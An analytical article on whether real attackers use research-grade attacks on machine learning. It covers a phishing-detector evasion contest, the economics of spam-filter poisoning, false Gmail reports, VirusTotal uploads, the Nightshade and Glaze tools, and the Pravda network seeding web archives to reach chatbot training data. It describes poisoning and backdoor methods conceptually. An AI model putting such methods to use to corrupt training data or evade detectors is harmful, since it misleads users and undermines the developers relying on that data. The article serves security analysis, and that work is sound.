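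In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages.

| Place | Queries to the detectors | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Expert knowledge of web pages |
| Second | 343 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | Expert knowledge of web pages |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The winners, a team of two, finished on the last day of the 42-day contest. But the rules rewarded teams for using few queries. The winners said they had first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds after seeing how few a rival had needed. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that copying a model may take less human effort, so an attacker with unlimited queries might well prefer it to relying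 on expertise.

Research papers rarely consider such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, for things such as projectors or paid queries, and none included the cost of people's time.

### Attackers take the cheapest route that works

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheaper way to reach their goal. For example, a phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to pay someone to calculate gradients.

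Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, thinks the main cost is engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognizable mark on them. In an online discussion that the paper reproduces, he wrote that the calculation itself "is not the expensive part".

This could apply, for example, to a hypothetical spammer who wants to corrupt a filter and can either file false reports or use gradients to craft poisoned emails. The expected profit from each method is its chance of success times the gain, minus its cost.

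| Method | Cost | Chance of success | Expected profit if success is worth $10,000 | Expected profit if success is worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | $500 | 20% | $1,500 | $19,500 |
| Gradient-based attack, built from scratch | $8,000 | 60% | −$2,000 | $52,000 |
| Gradient-based attack, using a free tool | $1,000 | 60% | $5,000 | $59,000 |

An ordinary spammer does better with false reports than with a gradient-based attack built from scratch. The gradient-based attack becomes the better choice if the target is valuable enough or if somebody publishes a tool. We can therefore infer little about an intelligence agency from evidence that most criminals use crude methods, and that evidence can go out of date. The paper's cases are all from 2020 to 2022, and language models can now write much of the code that Berlin considered expensive.

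MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalog of attacks on AI, describes attackers who look for published research on a model's weaknesses and then for existing code that carries out the attack. MITRE classes this kind of search as "demonstrated", a weaker label than the "realized" it gives some other techniques.

### Does the argument apply to poisoning?

None of the paper's case studies is about poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss it mainly as a question of terminology, arguing that a real attacker may poison a dataset to get past a detector but doesn't want to poison it for its own sake. The backdoor in the spam filter example fits this description because it is meant to deliver a scam.

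Their survey of research does include poisoning, the subject of 18 of the 88 papers. Four of these appeared in 2019, three in 2020 and 11 in 2021. They suspect that the Microsoft interviews caused the rise. If so, the answers of about ten organizations helped determine what researchers studied. But the total number of papers on attacks also rose in 2021, and the increase in poisoning's share, from 15% to 27%, could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

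The economic argument probably applies more strongly to gradient-based poisoning than to gradient-based evasion. The calculation is harder, and the attacker has to wait for the victim to retrain the model before learning whether the attack worked. Defenses like Facebook's would also catch some of the fake accounts an attacker needs to file false reports.

However, hiding a model from outsiders protects it better against evasion than against poisoning. On its blog Securelist, the security company Kaspersky discusses a spam model that outsiders can't query directly because it is only one part of a larger system. This makes evasion difficult, but attackers can still send emails for the model to learn from. Kaspersky considers poisoning "far more dangerous" for that model.

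Phishers had a similar opportunity to poison the phishing detector. The company's analysts examined the uncertain pages, which the company then used to improve the detector, so phishers were already supplying some of its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone took advantage of this.

Looking for gradients is also a poor way to tell whether attackers use research on poisoning, because much of that research doesn't involve them. Neither the dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues nor buying expired web domains requires gradients. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which just mislabeling training examples noticeably harmed several standard types of model. A criminal who mislabels data may therefore be using a published technique without having read any of the research.

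More sophisticated methods mainly make poisoning harder to spot. *SAGE* (2026) describes "clean-label" attacks, which alter an example but leave its label correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes one version, in which the attacker crafts an example whose internal representation in the model is nearly the same as that of the item the attacker wants misclassified. An attacker has little reason to use these methods if nobody checks the labels.

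Raff, Benaroch and Farris are more dismissive of poisoning in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They call it "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system and "impractical" for attackers with full knowledge. They looked for real cases, mainly in MITRE's collection, and found none in which the attacker had little or partial knowledge.

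Their method made such cases hard to find because they excluded attacks carried out without an algorithm, such as the one on Tay, and cases that had no second source with details. The two cases they list under poisoning by fully informed attackers aren't really poisoning. One involves a printed patch that stops a camera from recognizing its wearer, and in the other a company accidentally exposed its training data.

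Raff and colleagues also calculate when a company should use a model that resists attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, the resistant model is worthwhile only if the accuracy it loses is less than A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of predictions that are attacks. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the loss must be below 0.95 percentage points. For poisoning, they set p at about zero based on their own judgment, so the calculation isn't evidence that poisoning is rare.

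### What people have actually tried

The documented attempts differ a good deal in how clearly they affected a trained model.

| Attempt | Method | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| False reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Marking spam as "not spam" in bulk | Not disclosed |
| Bad files on VirusTotal, 2012 | Getting harmless files flagged as malicious | Antivirus products made errors, but perhaps not because of training |
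| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal, around 2020 | Uploading automatically altered copies | Claimed, but not shown |
| Artists' image tools, since 2023 | Gradient-based changes to pictures | Shown in experiments, unknown in commercial models |
| Pravda network, reported in 2025 and 2026 | Publishing millions of articles | Not yet testable |

**False spam reports.** The Gmail case is the best sourced, because Bursztein was describing attacks on Google's own product. Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", and there were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is clearly attempted poisoning, and the attackers needed only a lot of accounts. Bursztein doesn't say whether the filter got worse. The recommended defenses include limiting how much each user can contribute to the training data and testing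 every new version of a filter on a fixed set of emails before releasing it.

**Uploads to VirusTotal.** VirusTotal is a website that checks files with many antivirus products and shares the results with security companies. An experiment publicized in 2010 showed how errors could spread through it. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies also flagged them, according to a Reuters report quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

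Somebody later used this technique in a real attack. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that an unknown party had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, causing false alarms in several companies' antivirus software. Kaspersky's own software wrongly flagged files from the gaming platform Steam, among others. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin the following year to discuss the attack but didn't establish who was behind it. Two former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had itself tricked rivals in this way, which the company denied.

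These attacks did damage, but they may not have been data poisoning. The uploads poisoned a model if a company used a rival's verdicts as training labels, but not if it only copied them into a list of malicious files. The public accounts don't show which happened.

The ransomware case is weaker evidence of poisoning than its usual description suggests. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of similar files from one ransomware family on VirusTotal. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had produced variants with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some wouldn't run, but security products still assigned them to the family. An entry prepared for MITRE's collection, *added VirusTotal case-study*, goes further, stating that the files "poisoned the dataset" behind those products' models. But the variants shared at least 74%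 of their code, so an existing detector could have recognized them without learning from them.

**Artists' image tools.** Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from researchers at the University of Chicago. Nightshade can subtly alter a picture of a dog so that an image model represents it much like a cat. If a developer trains an image generator on enough of these pictures, it starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. Nightshade is the clearest example of a published tool making a sophisticated attack easy to carry out, because it calculates the changes with gradients that artists don't need to understand.

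It isn't publicly known whether these tools have damaged a commercial image generator. Raff and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* by Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022), which argues that similar software won't protect photos from face recognition, because people can't change the photos that others have already collected and a developer can wait for a newer model that isn't fooled.

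**Mass-produced propaganda.** The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and similar sources. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Some evidence of intent comes from an entry in the AI Incident Database, which quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by spreading such stories "we can actually change worldwide AI".

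NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time when asked about them. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it has just found, so this result doesn't show that anyone poisoned the chatbots' training data. In *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy blurred this distinction by saying that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

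*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, looked at training data more directly by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure is only about 0.002% of the roughly two billion items in a single monthly release, but it is far more than the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments. However, those experiments only taught models to react to a rare trigger, not to change their answers about a war.

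DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1, ends in December 2023. Instead, it tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether the model could continue the text. The model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

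The model couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta may have filtered out those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but the RT result supports a narrower claim, that propaganda reaches models. It doesn't show that RT wrote the article for models to train on, or that the article changed the model's answers to users.

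Ordinary web design made a large difference to how much text crawlers could collect. The Pravda site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the pages easy to collect. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked were empty.

### Is poisoning rare, or just crude?

Apart from the artists' tools, these attempts were crude, but crude attacks can still be common. Bursztein saw false reports "regularly", so poisoning could be an everyday nuisance for a large email provider even if it is almost unknown elsewhere.

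Crude attempts are also easier to notice. A flood of false reports shows up as a spike on a graph, whereas a few altered examples with correct labels may leave no visible sign. Suppose attackers make 80 crude attempts and 20 sophisticated ones, and defenders notice half of the crude attempts but only 5% of the sophisticated ones. Defenders would then record 40 crude attempts and one sophisticated attempt, so sophisticated poisoning would make up about 2% of recorded attempts but 20% of actual ones.

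The absence of gradient-based attacks from incident databases is weak evidence that attackers don't use them, because victims can seldom tell how an attacker produced a poisoned file, and many incidents are never reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this about their own title, ending the paper by saying that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet!"
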